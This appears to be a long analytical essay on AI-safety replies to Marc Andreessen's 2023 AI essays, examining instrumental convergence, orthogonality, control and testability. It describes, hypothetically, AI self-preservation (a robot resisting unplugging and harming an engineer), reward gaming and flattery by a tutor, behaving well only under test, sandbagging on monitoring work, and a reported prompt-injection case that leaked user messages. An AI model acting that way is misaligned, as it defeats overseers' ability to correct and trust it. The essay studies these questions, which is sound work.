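# Replies from the AI safety community to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

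## What Andreessen wrote and who replied

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and venture capitalist. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, an early web browser that led to the founding of Netscape. In 2009 he co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He published two essays on the firm's website in 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World* in June and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October. He argued that artificial intelligence will improve almost every part of life, that companies should build it as fast as they can, and that the fear of AI wiping out humanity is irrational. Several writers who take that fear seriously replied, mainly to the June essay, where he discusses the danger at some length.

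Andreessen has an audience well beyond his industry. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson called him "a public intellectual of sorts", largely because of earlier essays such as *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011). Andreessen also has a financial interest in AI through his firm, a16z, which backs AI start-ups including Cognition, the maker of a programming agent. The firm's investment notices appear beside its *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026).

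Two terms recur throughout the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users when its makers wanted it to inform them is slightly misaligned. The people who answered Andreessen worry that the same fault in a system far more capable than any person could cause an existential catastrophe, because nobody could correct it in time.

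### The June essay

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Andreessen's essay appeared a week later, on 6 June. He told Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, 2023). The essay is nearly 7,000 words long, according to the count published with a podcast his firm released ten days later (Andreessen and Casado, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, 2023).

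Andreessen starts by defining AI as a computer program like any other, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He bases his optimism on the value of human intelligence. Decades of social science, he writes, show that smarter people do better in almost everything, from health and income to parenting, and over some 4,000 years people have used their intelligence to raise living standards about 10,000-fold. He says AI will multiply that intelligence and give every child an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist, artist and head of government a similar assistant. He predicts faster growth, and even expects wars to kill fewer people because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer terrible decisions.

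The evidence Andreessen cites is about human intelligence, which people use for their own ends. It applies to AI only if AI systems stay under their owners' control. At this point in the essay he states that they do without arguing for it, and he defends the claim later, in a few lines on extinction.

Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to a moral panic, which he says every important technology has set off, from electric lighting to the internet. He concedes that a panic doesn't rule out a real concern. But he thinks people are already using this one for their own ends, and he explains how with an economists' model called "Baptists and bootleggers", in which sincere reformers give cover to people who profit from the new rules. The name comes from American Prohibition, when devout Christians campaigned against alcohol and smugglers grew rich once the law had shut their legal competitors.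 In the AI version, the Baptists are those who sincerely believe in existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the reform that followed the financial crisis.

He then says that exposing motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He considers five risks and rejects four.

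Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is "math – code – computers" and not a living thing. He objects that nobody has stated the fear as a falsifiable hypothesis, and he compares the movement behind it to an apocalyptic cult.

Under social harm, Andreessen discusses hate speech and misinformation, drawing on his experience of social media. He links AI alignment with trust and safety, the work of online platforms on harmful content. He grants that some restrictions are unavoidable, because every country bans some speech. But he argues that once a system of restriction exists, governments and pressure groups will demand that it cover more and more, and he expects the same to happen to what AI may say. He thinks the stakes are higher than with social media, because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

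Andreessen writes that people worried about harmful content use the term "AI alignment", and that those worried about extinction used to speak of "AI safety". But many in the second group use "alignment" for the problem they fear, a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. A reader who knows the term only from his essay would mistake alignment research for a branch of content moderation.

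Andreessen says that people who expect mass unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that when machines make production cheaper, prices fall and buyers spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. Wages also rise, because employers compete for workers whose output has gone up. He applies this reasoning even to an AI that could do all existing human work. Prices would drop to almost nothing, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire both people and AI to meet it. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, which he says is why Tesla went from an expensive sports car to cheaper models. He blames present inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks government intervention keeps new technology out.

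The risk Andreessen accepts as real is misuse. He writes that there is "no question" AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He argues that a ban would not help, since anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source code, and stopping them would take a totalitarian state. He would rely on existing laws against hacking, theft and bioweapons, and on AI as a defence, for instance cryptographic signatures that prove a video is genuine. He disagrees with his critics over whether AI can also be dangerous without a person directing it towards harm.

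He thinks a greater danger than any of these is that China will achieve "global AI dominance" and spread its use of AI for controlling populations. He therefore wants large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, with no government-protected cartel and no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He also wants governments to work with companies on defences against misuse, and to join the private sector and the scientific establishment in a drive for Western dominance in AI.

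### The October manifesto

Andreessen posted the second essay on 16 October 2023. It is shorter than the first, at 5,221 words by the count in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), and much broader. Most of it is short statements beginning "We believe", and one short section is about AI.

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argues that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so Andreessen concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He argues that free markets put technology to use in ways that benefit the public, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces. He calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine",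 a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and wants to speed it up deliberately, with cheap energy and machine intelligence each helping to expand the other. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" and slowing it down as a form of murder, because people would die whom AI could have saved.

In a section near the end of the manifesto, headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and against life for sixty years, and he lists twelve of the names it has gone by. The first is "existential risk". The others include "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology that might do grave harm until they have good reason to think it safe.

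The manifesto includes existential risk in that list but gives no argument against it. It does not repeat the June essay's objections that AI is not alive and that the fear cannot be tested. Andreessen instead declares that people "will always be the masters of technology". The "patron saints" he names at the end include two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, which had popularised effective accelerationism, a movement for developing technology at full speed. Axios treated most of the manifesto as a statement of faith in technology and dislike of regulation, but said that Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end.

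### The people who answered

Many of the replies came from two neighbouring communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalist community is a loose network of people, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, around LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning, decision-making and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members were debating the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and its discussion site is the EA Forum. Many of its members give AI risk a high priority.

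Neither effective altruism nor progress studies, a movement that studies and promotes technological progress, is hostile to technology. Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* traces both to the same milieu of "California techies crossed with wonky economists". Andreessen's critics from that milieu mostly shared his hopes for growth and medicine.

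Zvi Mowshowitz, the best-known respondent, was among the first to reply, though only briefly at first. He is a commentator, not a researcher, and writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He publishes so much on AI that *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the interview podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". In *AI #15*, his weekly round-up of 8 June, Mowshowitz (2023) called Andreessen's arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author". He had drafted detailed answers to Andreessen and to another writer he respected, but deleted them because he decided that they missed the point. The following week he published *The Dial of Progress*, a fairly sympathetic explanation of why two intelligent people, Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, would make such arguments.

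A LessWrong contributor went through the June essay point by point in a post called *Why AI may not save the world*. He works in private equity, says that AI is not his field, and is as enthusiastic about the technology as Andreessen. He opposes a ban, thinks nobody could stop AI development, and would rather the West came out ahead than China. He objects that Andreessen dismisses serious dangers with superficial claims.

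On the EA Forum, a member who hoped to interview or debate Andreessen asked others for their best responses. The thread is more a request for help than a reply, and it is weak evidence of what effective altruists think. One commenter thought Andreessen had exaggerated the benefits of AI and that the people worried about it had exaggerated the risks. The commenter also criticized the passage on war, arguing that armies want to kill the enemy, so better advice might make them better at killing.

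Few of the respondents are trained AI researchers. One exception is Sherjil Ozair, a machine-learning researcher who called the essay "Cargo Cult Optimism", a phrase Mowshowitz passed on to his readers. Criticism also came from outside the safety community. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from a venture capital firm with no obvious objection to Andreessen's line of work, faults him for attacking the people who raise concerns without answering the concerns. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, made much the same objection in his marginal notes on the essay. His agreement carries some weight because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone and so was not defending a belief in extinction risk.

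Dwarkesh Patel wrote the most direct challenge to Andreessen's argument, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. Patel is a podcaster, not a researcher, and earlier in 2023 he had interviewed Andreessen and introduced him as "brilliant". Andreessen reportedly blocked him on Twitter over his criticism. People usually describe the block as a response to Patel's criticism of the October manifesto, but *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* answers the June essay. Either the block came that summer, or Patel criticised the manifesto separately and that provoked it.

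Being blocked by Andreessen was common. CNNMoney's *Being blocked by Marc Andreessen is the new cool* (2015) described a list of 201 accounts whose owners said he had blocked them, many of whom had never attacked him personally. The man who kept the list said Andreessen blocked him after a tweet about the hype over bitcoin.

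## The argument that AI is only code and so cannot have goals

Andreessen gives his reason for rejecting extinction risk in one short paragraph and a two-sentence summary. The category error he sees in the fear is the mistake of ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks how much the number seven weighs. AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. In steps, the argument is this:

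1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers.
2. AI is not alive.
3. Evolution did not shape AI to fight for survival, as it shaped animals and people.
4. Only living things that evolved in this way want anything or have goals.
5. So AI cannot come to want to kill people.

Andreessen states the first three premises but not the fourth, which he needs because AI's not being alive doesn't by itself imply anything about goals. His claim that people own and control AI is separate, since something can be out of control without having desires, like a lorry with failed brakes, or have desires and still be under control, like a trained dog that obeys its owner.

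AI consists of mathematics and code, but we can infer little from that about how it behaves. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture to AI researchers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. He said he didn't care whether it was built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

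The word "code" also suggests that a programmer wrote down what the system will do. With a large neural network, engineers write the training program, and training then sets billions of numbers that determine the system's behaviour. The private equity investor who answered Andreessen on LessWrong thought it very likely that AI could develop goals nobody had coded. He pointed out that nobody knows what happens inside large language models, and his other support was a list of eminent people who agree with him. Our ignorance about the models is a good reason to doubt the claim that AI cannot have goals, but a poor reason to think it very likely that AI could develop them.

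### Life, consciousness and goal-directed behaviour

The fourth premise treats several properties as one. Being alive means having biological processes such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. Being conscious means that it feels like something to be that thing. Wanting, in the everyday sense, means feeling drawn to something, though many philosophers use the word for any inner state that leads a system to bring about an outcome. Goal-directed behaviour steers towards an outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear, whether or not the system feels anything.

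Life, consciousness and goal-directed behavior do not always occur together. An oak is alive, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. A chess program is neither alive nor conscious, yet its behavior is goal-directed. It searches through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the most promising move. If the opponent blocks an attack, the program searches again and finds another plan. A weaker player can be very confident that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

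A toaster heats its element for a set time and stops, even if there is no bread in it or a jammed slice is burning. It is as lifeless as the chess program, so lifelessness can't explain why only the chess program shows goal-directed behaviour. Andreessen generalised from a machine without such behaviour to machines in general. One EA Forum commenter similarly complained that he groups AI with technologies that are already safe and so assumes what he should prove.

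The safety argument depends only on goal-directed behaviour. If a system far more capable than people steers towards an outcome they could not survive, the danger to them is the same whether or not it feels anything. The LessWrong contributor made this point when he conceded that AI may never be conscious. The EA Forum member who wanted to debate Andreessen also said it was a mistake to conclude from "AI has no intentions" that "there is no need to worry".

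In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs pointed out an inconsistency. Early on, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love". A few pages later, he says AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs called this a bait and switch. He predicted that the essay would never explain how a machine could have every human virtue and no vice. He also guessed that Andreessen would say the chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife was only processing language and wasn't trying to do anything.

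Andreessen could avoid the contradiction by saying that "compassionate" describes only the tutor's behaviour, meaning its patience and comforting words. But then a machine can also have goals in that behavioural sense, which is all his critics' argument requires. If compassion and goals both require feeling, his tutor isn't compassionate.

The other replies said less about the premises. Point Nine joked that the "not alive" sentence could win a prize for packing in the most questionable assumptions, but did not list them. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz offered no rebuttal on this point and reported that the journalist Matthew Yglesias had found no actual argument. That is a little unfair, because Andreessen does have an argument, though he never defends the premise it depends on.

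### Why a machine without instincts might protect itself

Andreessen is right that AI has no evolved instinct for survival. Animals fight for their lives because ancestors that did so left more offspring, and a computer program has no such ancestry. Safety researchers had accepted this long before he wrote. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warned against reading human drives into machines, as people do when they say a car "didn't want to start". He thought an artificial mind might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a beach, and might place no value on its own survival.

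Bostrom argued that such a machine could still have a reason to protect itself. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, it can often do more to achieve that goal if it is still running. It then has an instrumental reason to keep running, even if it does not value its own existence.

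Omohundro (2013) had used chess to make the same point in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He imagined a robot whose utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, counts only chess games won against good players. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if an engineer unplugs it. An action that lowers the risk of unplugging by one percentage point is then worth ten wins, and the robot will take it if doing so loses fewer than ten. Harming the engineer doesn't lower the robot's score, because the utility function doesn't count harm.

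The same reasoning gives the robot other aims. More computing power would help it win more games, so it has a reason to break into other computers. It would also resist being made to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends, while some adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted.

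Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups most of these together as forms of power. The thesis assumes only that the agent is reasonably good at choosing means to its ends, so it can apply even when nobody knows the agent's final goals.

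An agent may use a lot of resources even if its goal is modest. Bostrom considered a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the machine had no other goal and the resources were free, it would have no reason to stop.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests a felt urge, and he compared the tendencies with filing a tax return. Nobody has an instinct to file a return, but most people file one because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with their other goals. The comparison counters Andreessen's point about evolution, since an agent can acquire a goal by working out what its other goals require.

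Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued instead that evolution will apply to AI. In a passage from Time magazine that *AI #15* quotes, he wrote that competition among AI systems would favour selfishness and self-preservation. The economist Robin Hanson replied that evolution had designed everything on Earth, so it was odd to fear it in AI especially. A better objection is that companies decide which systems to copy. At least while they do, selection could favour obedience, much as farmers bred cattle to be docile.

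### Objections to instrumental convergence

Omohundro's chess robot is very unlike a real chess program. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a Utrecht University research project, argues that a program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it. A chess program chooses among chess moves, and stopping an engineer from pulling the plug is not one of them, so no amount of computing power will lead the program to try it.

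That is correct about chess programs, so although they show that lifeless code can steer towards a goal, they give no evidence that it will defend itself. The blogger conceded that a program able to act outside the game might well find the tactics Omohundro describes, but thought that assuming such a program begged the question, and had trouble picturing a search space as general as human thought.

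When Andreessen wrote, developers were already connecting language models to the web and other software, and they have since built agents that write and run programs. These systems may have no single, well-defined search space, but they can take many actions outside any one task.

Other objections concern the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with most of his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

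Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. He represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states that better satisfy those desires. He then picks the function at random and asks whether the agent is more likely than chance to choose certain kinds of action. An agent with *n* options and no bias would choose each with probability 1/*n*.

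He finds that the agent tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. He concludes that the thesis at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligent machines would bring catastrophe by default.

An AI's bias towards keeping its desires is still a worry, because developers who discover that a system has the wrong goal will want to change it. Goals are random in Gallow's model, whereas developers train real systems for particular tasks. This training may make harmless goals more likely than in the model, but it may also favour goals for which staying in operation is useful, such as running a business for years.

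Two papers object that agents usually care about more than one thing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. If an office assistant aims both to finish a report and to obey its manager, refusing to shut down would help the first aim but defeat the second. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that those who predict catastrophe must show not only that power would be useful to AI systems, but also that the systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to gain it.

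In Omohundro's example, the robot harms the engineer because its utility function gives harm no weight. If the function treated harming a person as being as bad as losing a million wins, the robot would let him unplug it. Omohundro would agree, since he defined drives as tendencies that operate unless something contradicts them, and he wanted designers to build in cooperative goals. The disagreement is about how hard it is to do that reliably. These objections give Andreessen reason to doubt that catastrophe is likely, but they do not support his claim that the fear is a category error. All three philosophical papers discuss how artificial agents with goals would behave, and Gallow explicitly grants that his imagined agent has desires.

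### Whether people control AI

Andreessen's claim that people own and control AI combines a legal fact about ownership with a prediction about control. Ownership determines who may give orders and who is liable for damage, but it doesn't ensure that a machine does what its owner intends. The dispute is over whether people will keep control of very capable systems, so he can't assume that they will.

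Bostrom argued that if designers can give a system a goal that it stably pursues, they can predict that it will pursue that goal. Andreessen makes the same claim without the condition. An off switch is also not enough by itself. Omohundro's example begins with roboticists who assure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine, but unplugging it works only if the machine has no reason and no means to stop them.

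The week's news in *AI #15* included a small, real failure of control. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor showed that after ChatGPT visited one malicious web page, it sent each of the user's later messages to that site. OpenAI owned the system and the user was giving it instructions, but text on a stranger's page directed it. The case shows that people can own or use a system without controlling it. Because a person was behind the attack, it is an example of misuse and not evidence that AI will pursue aims of its own.

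### A stronger version of Andreessen's argument

Andreessen could drop the point about life and argue that talk of AI goals is loose metaphor. Gallow raises this possibility and sets it aside. He asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it, and why clever technology should differ from most technology, which has desires only metaphorically. The Utrecht blog post takes a similar view, arguing that the goals belong to a chess program's makers rather than the program, and that saying it wants to win is a useful way for designers to talk.

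An AI may have goals only in a metaphorical sense, but that would do little to make it safer. A heat-seeking missile seeks heat only in that sense, and a pilot it is chasing still has to get away from it. Bostrom allowed for this possibility and suggested "optimization process" as a neutral name for a system with nothing resembling human beliefs or desires.

A more serious objection is that trained networks may not have stable aims. Bostrom's argument starts from a system with a goal about the future, and a language model may have no such goal. It can argue for a new airport and then, when asked, argue against it just as fluently. Fortune (2023) summarized Andreessen's view as being that AI, however powerful, is a technical development that responds to prompts. If a system's apparent aims last only as long as a prompt, it has little reason to protect itself for the sake of future success.

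A LessWrong user gave a technical version of this argument in a comment on *The Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz's follow-up. The commenter wrote that current AI systems, and most plausible future ones, have no incentive to learn instrumental goals. Systems with great freedom of action might learn them if trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program gets rewards for good results, but the commenter considered such systems useless in practice. That was a reasonable view of chatbots in 2023, but it is much weaker now that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks.

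If this stronger version were correct, it would show that these systems are unlikely to seek power and that the argument from instrumental convergence does not apply to them. People could still misuse the systems, and the systems could still do damage by mistake. But this would be a finding about how particular systems behave, which experiments can test and a new training method could change, whereas a category error is supposed to hold for every possible AI. There is also commercial pressure to make AI more goal-directed, because customers want agents that keep working towards a result when something gets in the way.

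## The arguments about misalignment that the essays leave out

Dwarkesh Patel's main complaint about the June essay is that Andreessen dismisses the concern that people may fail to control AI models, especially as the models reach and surpass human level. Such a failure could happen without anyone wanting a disaster. Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the nuclear plant at Chernobyl did not want it to melt down.

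The complaint is mostly fair. Andreessen promised to consider the arguments on their merits, but after calling the fear a category error, he turned to the motives of the people who hold it. He never discusses how developers give a system its aims or how they could check that they had succeeded, which is where people who worry about misalignment expect problems to start.

### What Andreessen would have had to answer

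The worry about misalignment rests on four arguments. An AI tutor for every child, one of the products Andreessen looks forward to, can illustrate all four.

Developers of an AI tutor want it to help children learn. Training needs something a computer can score, and nobody can score understanding directly, so they use a stand-in such as test results or pupils' ratings. But a tutor can raise test results by drilling children on the questions most likely to come up, and it can raise ratings by praising poor work. A more capable tutor will find more of these shortcuts, and the developers can penalise only the ones they know about.

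Even a perfect score would not show that a network has the aims its developers intended. Training adjusts the network until it scores well on the examples it meets, and quite different tendencies can produce the same score. An AI tutor that aims for children's understanding and one that aims for its grader's approval may look identical for years, until the two aims conflict. The usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many offspring but gave people a desire for sex, which they now often satisfy while using contraception. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking featuring Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this comparison and the difference between superficial helpfulness and "deeply embedded, unintended AI motivations". Andreessen rejects a different comparison, in which AI inherits a taste for combat as animals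 did. Even if he is right about that, he still has to explain why training would produce exactly the aims that developers intended.

A capable system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Suppose the tutor can tell a test from a real lesson, and its developers retrain it when it does badly on tests. If it has aims of its own, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to pass. Or it may have no plan and have simply learned to behave well in situations that look like tests. Either way, the developers learn little from the tests about how it behaves in lessons.

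Competition makes these problems worse. A school that checks every lesson spends more than one that trusts the AI tutor, and companies and armies face the same pressure. Each decision to hand over a task may be sensible, yet together they could leave people unable to overrule the systems they depend on. Andreessen expects AI to become the control layer for everything, but he worries only about which people will set its rules. Patel thought China would probably ignore alignment, and that this would cause much of the harm if it developed AI first. He may be wrong about China, since a government that wants AI to follow the party line has a strong motive to make it obedient. Even so, a race gives both the United States and China a reason to cut their checks short.

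None of these arguments shows by itself that AI would cause extinction. A tutor that flatters children is a bad product that parents would complain about. The danger comes if such faults occur together in systems that people can no longer outwit or correct. Andreessen could have replied that developers will find the faults in time, or that training will get the systems' aims close enough to right. Both are serious positions, and he defended a version of the first later that month.

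### His answer to the paperclip argument

In his Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson asked Andreessen about accidental harm, particularly the paperclip problem. In this thought experiment, an AI tasked with making paperclips turns the whole world into them, including people. Andreessen said it contained a logical fallacy, because the AI has to be clever enough to evade every control, manipulate people and manufacture its own chips, yet "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips".

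The assumption Andreessen was attacking is called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom defended it in the same paper as instrumental convergence. He used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at finding means to ends. A brilliant chemist, for example, can spend a career on nerve gas without becoming a worse chemist. When Andreessen calls the paperclip maker stupid, he is objecting to its goal rather than its skill.

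Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise what matters and act on it. Andreessen could agree with them, but he would then be claiming that a very intelligent AI will have good goals, and he wrote in the essay that AI has no goals. Thompson raised a related problem when he asked whether Andreessen was relying on orthogonality too, since he was imagining a machine that is more intelligent than people but has no will. Andreessen replied by comparing the orthogonality thesis to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, which did not answer the question.

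As evidence, he said that anyone can have a moral argument with a chatbot and that chatbots are "really good at moral reasoning", so a superintelligent machine would be capable of it too. This is a good reply to the crudest version of the paperclip story, in which the machine doesn't grasp that people would object. It doesn't address a machine that knows people would object and carries on anyway, as human wrongdoers often do.

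Andreessen also told Thompson that an AI system contains only "what we design into it". Developers design the training, but the dispute is about whether the resulting system has the aims they intended.

### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Andreessen's best challenge to his opponents is his demand for a hypothesis that evidence could refute. In the June essay he asks, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" He told Thompson that he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found extrapolations billions of years into the future, with no hypothesis to test and no way to measure progress. Some later writing is open to the same complaint. Much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, consists of parables, and one of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI.

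Engineers judge the chance of a rare disaster by testing the steps that would lead to it. The misalignment arguments describe such steps, which can be tested even though human extinction cannot be. If the arguments are right, AI systems will develop unwanted tendencies during training, behave differently when they take a situation for a test, and sometimes do things that they can identify as wrong. The case for worry would be much weaker if models stopped doing these things as they became more capable, even in situations they could not recognise as tests.

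If Andreessen's critics take bad behaviour as proof of misalignment and good behaviour as proof of concealment, no evidence could count against their theory, and he would be right to reject it. They can avoid this by looking for evidence of concealment itself, for instance by comparing a system's behaviour when it identifies a situation as a likely test with its behaviour when it doesn't.

Thompson also asked Andreessen for a testable hypothesis of his own. Andreessen asked in reply whether existing systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". They were not, but the people he was answering mainly feared much more capable systems. When Thompson mentioned his encounter with Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Andreessen described a joke he liked, in which a monster from outer space can't understand why a human isn't afraid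 of it, and the human tells it to write an email.

Later in the interview, Thompson asked Andreessen what could change his mind. Andreessen said he would reconsider if an AI began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". His examples were building its own chip factories, developing a fusion generator, and hiring a hitman to kill him. Thompson suggested that people could then shut it down. It might be too late by then, because a system able to run factories and hire killers would have some means of protecting itself.

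Andreessen generally took an engineer's view. He thinks people have an excellent record of building things, testing them, finding out what is wrong with them and containing the risks. He called this the "constrained vision", the economist Thomas Sowell's term for the belief that people understand little and should proceed a step at a time. Thompson objected that Andreessen seemed quite unconstrained about the benefits. The method also works only if people can still correct their mistakes after making them and if tests show how the thing will behave in use.

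### What tests could and could not settle

Suppose researchers give an AI agent a programming task that it could finish by deceiving a stranger. In a separate conversation, they ask the agent whether such deception would be wrong. If it says yes but deceives the stranger anyway, then a system can reason correctly about an act and still commit it. That would undercut Andreessen's appeal to the moral reasoning of chatbots. It would also come close to meeting the general condition he gave Thompson, though it would fall far short of his examples.

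Researchers could also look for work that a model does badly on purpose. They might give it pairs of equally hard tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, where one appears to help people monitor AI and the other to make AI more capable. If the model did worse on the monitoring tasks and still reported that it had done its best, they would have reason to suspect an aim that its developers never intended. Repeating the comparison at several stages of training could show when the gap appeared. But the researchers would have to rule out the possibility that the model had simply had less practice at monitoring work. Even then, a small gap on one family of tasks wouldn't show that the model had a long-term plan.

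Researchers might put an older model and its successor in a closed computing environment with a deliberate flaw. If the older model exploited the flaw in half the trials and the newer one in hardly any, Andreessen could fairly say that building and testing had worked. But if the newer model's outputs also mentioned more often that it was probably in a test, the model might have better aims or might only be better at recognising tests. To find out which, the researchers would need trials that the model could not tell from ordinary use, and these would probably be harder to design for a more capable model.

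Experiments like these could therefore support or weaken the claim that AI systems pursue things their developers did not intend. They would provide much less evidence about extinction. To get from a deceived stranger to human extinction, one has to assume that AI systems become much more capable and that people fail for a long time to correct their faults, and no such experiment would measure how likely that is.

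### Andreessen's later interviews

Andreessen had several chances to add to what he had told Thompson. On 28 June 2023 he debated Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who regards existential risk as a serious concern. Harris (2023), in *Debating the Future of AI*, lists evolution and the alignment problem among their topics. According to Summify's automated summary of the episode, which has the same title, Andreessen again treated the risk as a category error and a superstition. Automated summaries can misreport a speaker, but this one is consistent with what he had written three weeks earlier.

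In an interview with the podcaster Jordan Harbinger, Andreessen explained why he thinks artificial general intelligence (AI about as versatile as a person) won't become autonomous. Two years after the essay, he was still arguing that AI is best understood as code, according to the summary of *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). He also compared fears about AI with the debates over nuclear power.

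In April 2026 Andreessen made a somewhat different argument. According to a16z's summary, he said that both utopians and doomers were too optimistic about the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy. This bears on the competition argument, because if institutions adopt AI slowly, people have longer to notice mistakes before they depend on it. But slow adoption would not give a system the right aims, and a capable system connected to the internet can do damage before most of the world adopts it.

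Andreessen's other interviews that year, as his firm describes them, focused on AI's benefits and what might hold them back. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effect would be overwhelmingly positive. The only public fears mentioned in the description of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) are automation and surveillance. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) takes its title from the slang term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. According to its summary, regulation, policy and infrastructure hold progress back more than technology does.

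### Whether slowing AI is a form of murder

In the October manifesto, Andreessen calls the deaths that slowing AI would cause "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, slightly overstates this, since some regulation might not slow AI. But Andreessen makes no exception for delays meant to make AI safer.

Andreessen has a point that delay can cause deaths. If a new treatment arrives a year late, some people die who would have lived, and officials rarely get the blame because nobody can name those people. But he is wrong to call such deaths murder, because a murderer intends to kill, while a regulator who holds back a drug for another trial is trying to prevent deaths, and sometimes succeeds. The blog post *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) complains that he condemns deaths that follow from holding AI back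 but says nothing similar about deaths that follow from a lack of oversight, such as those caused by self-driving cars.

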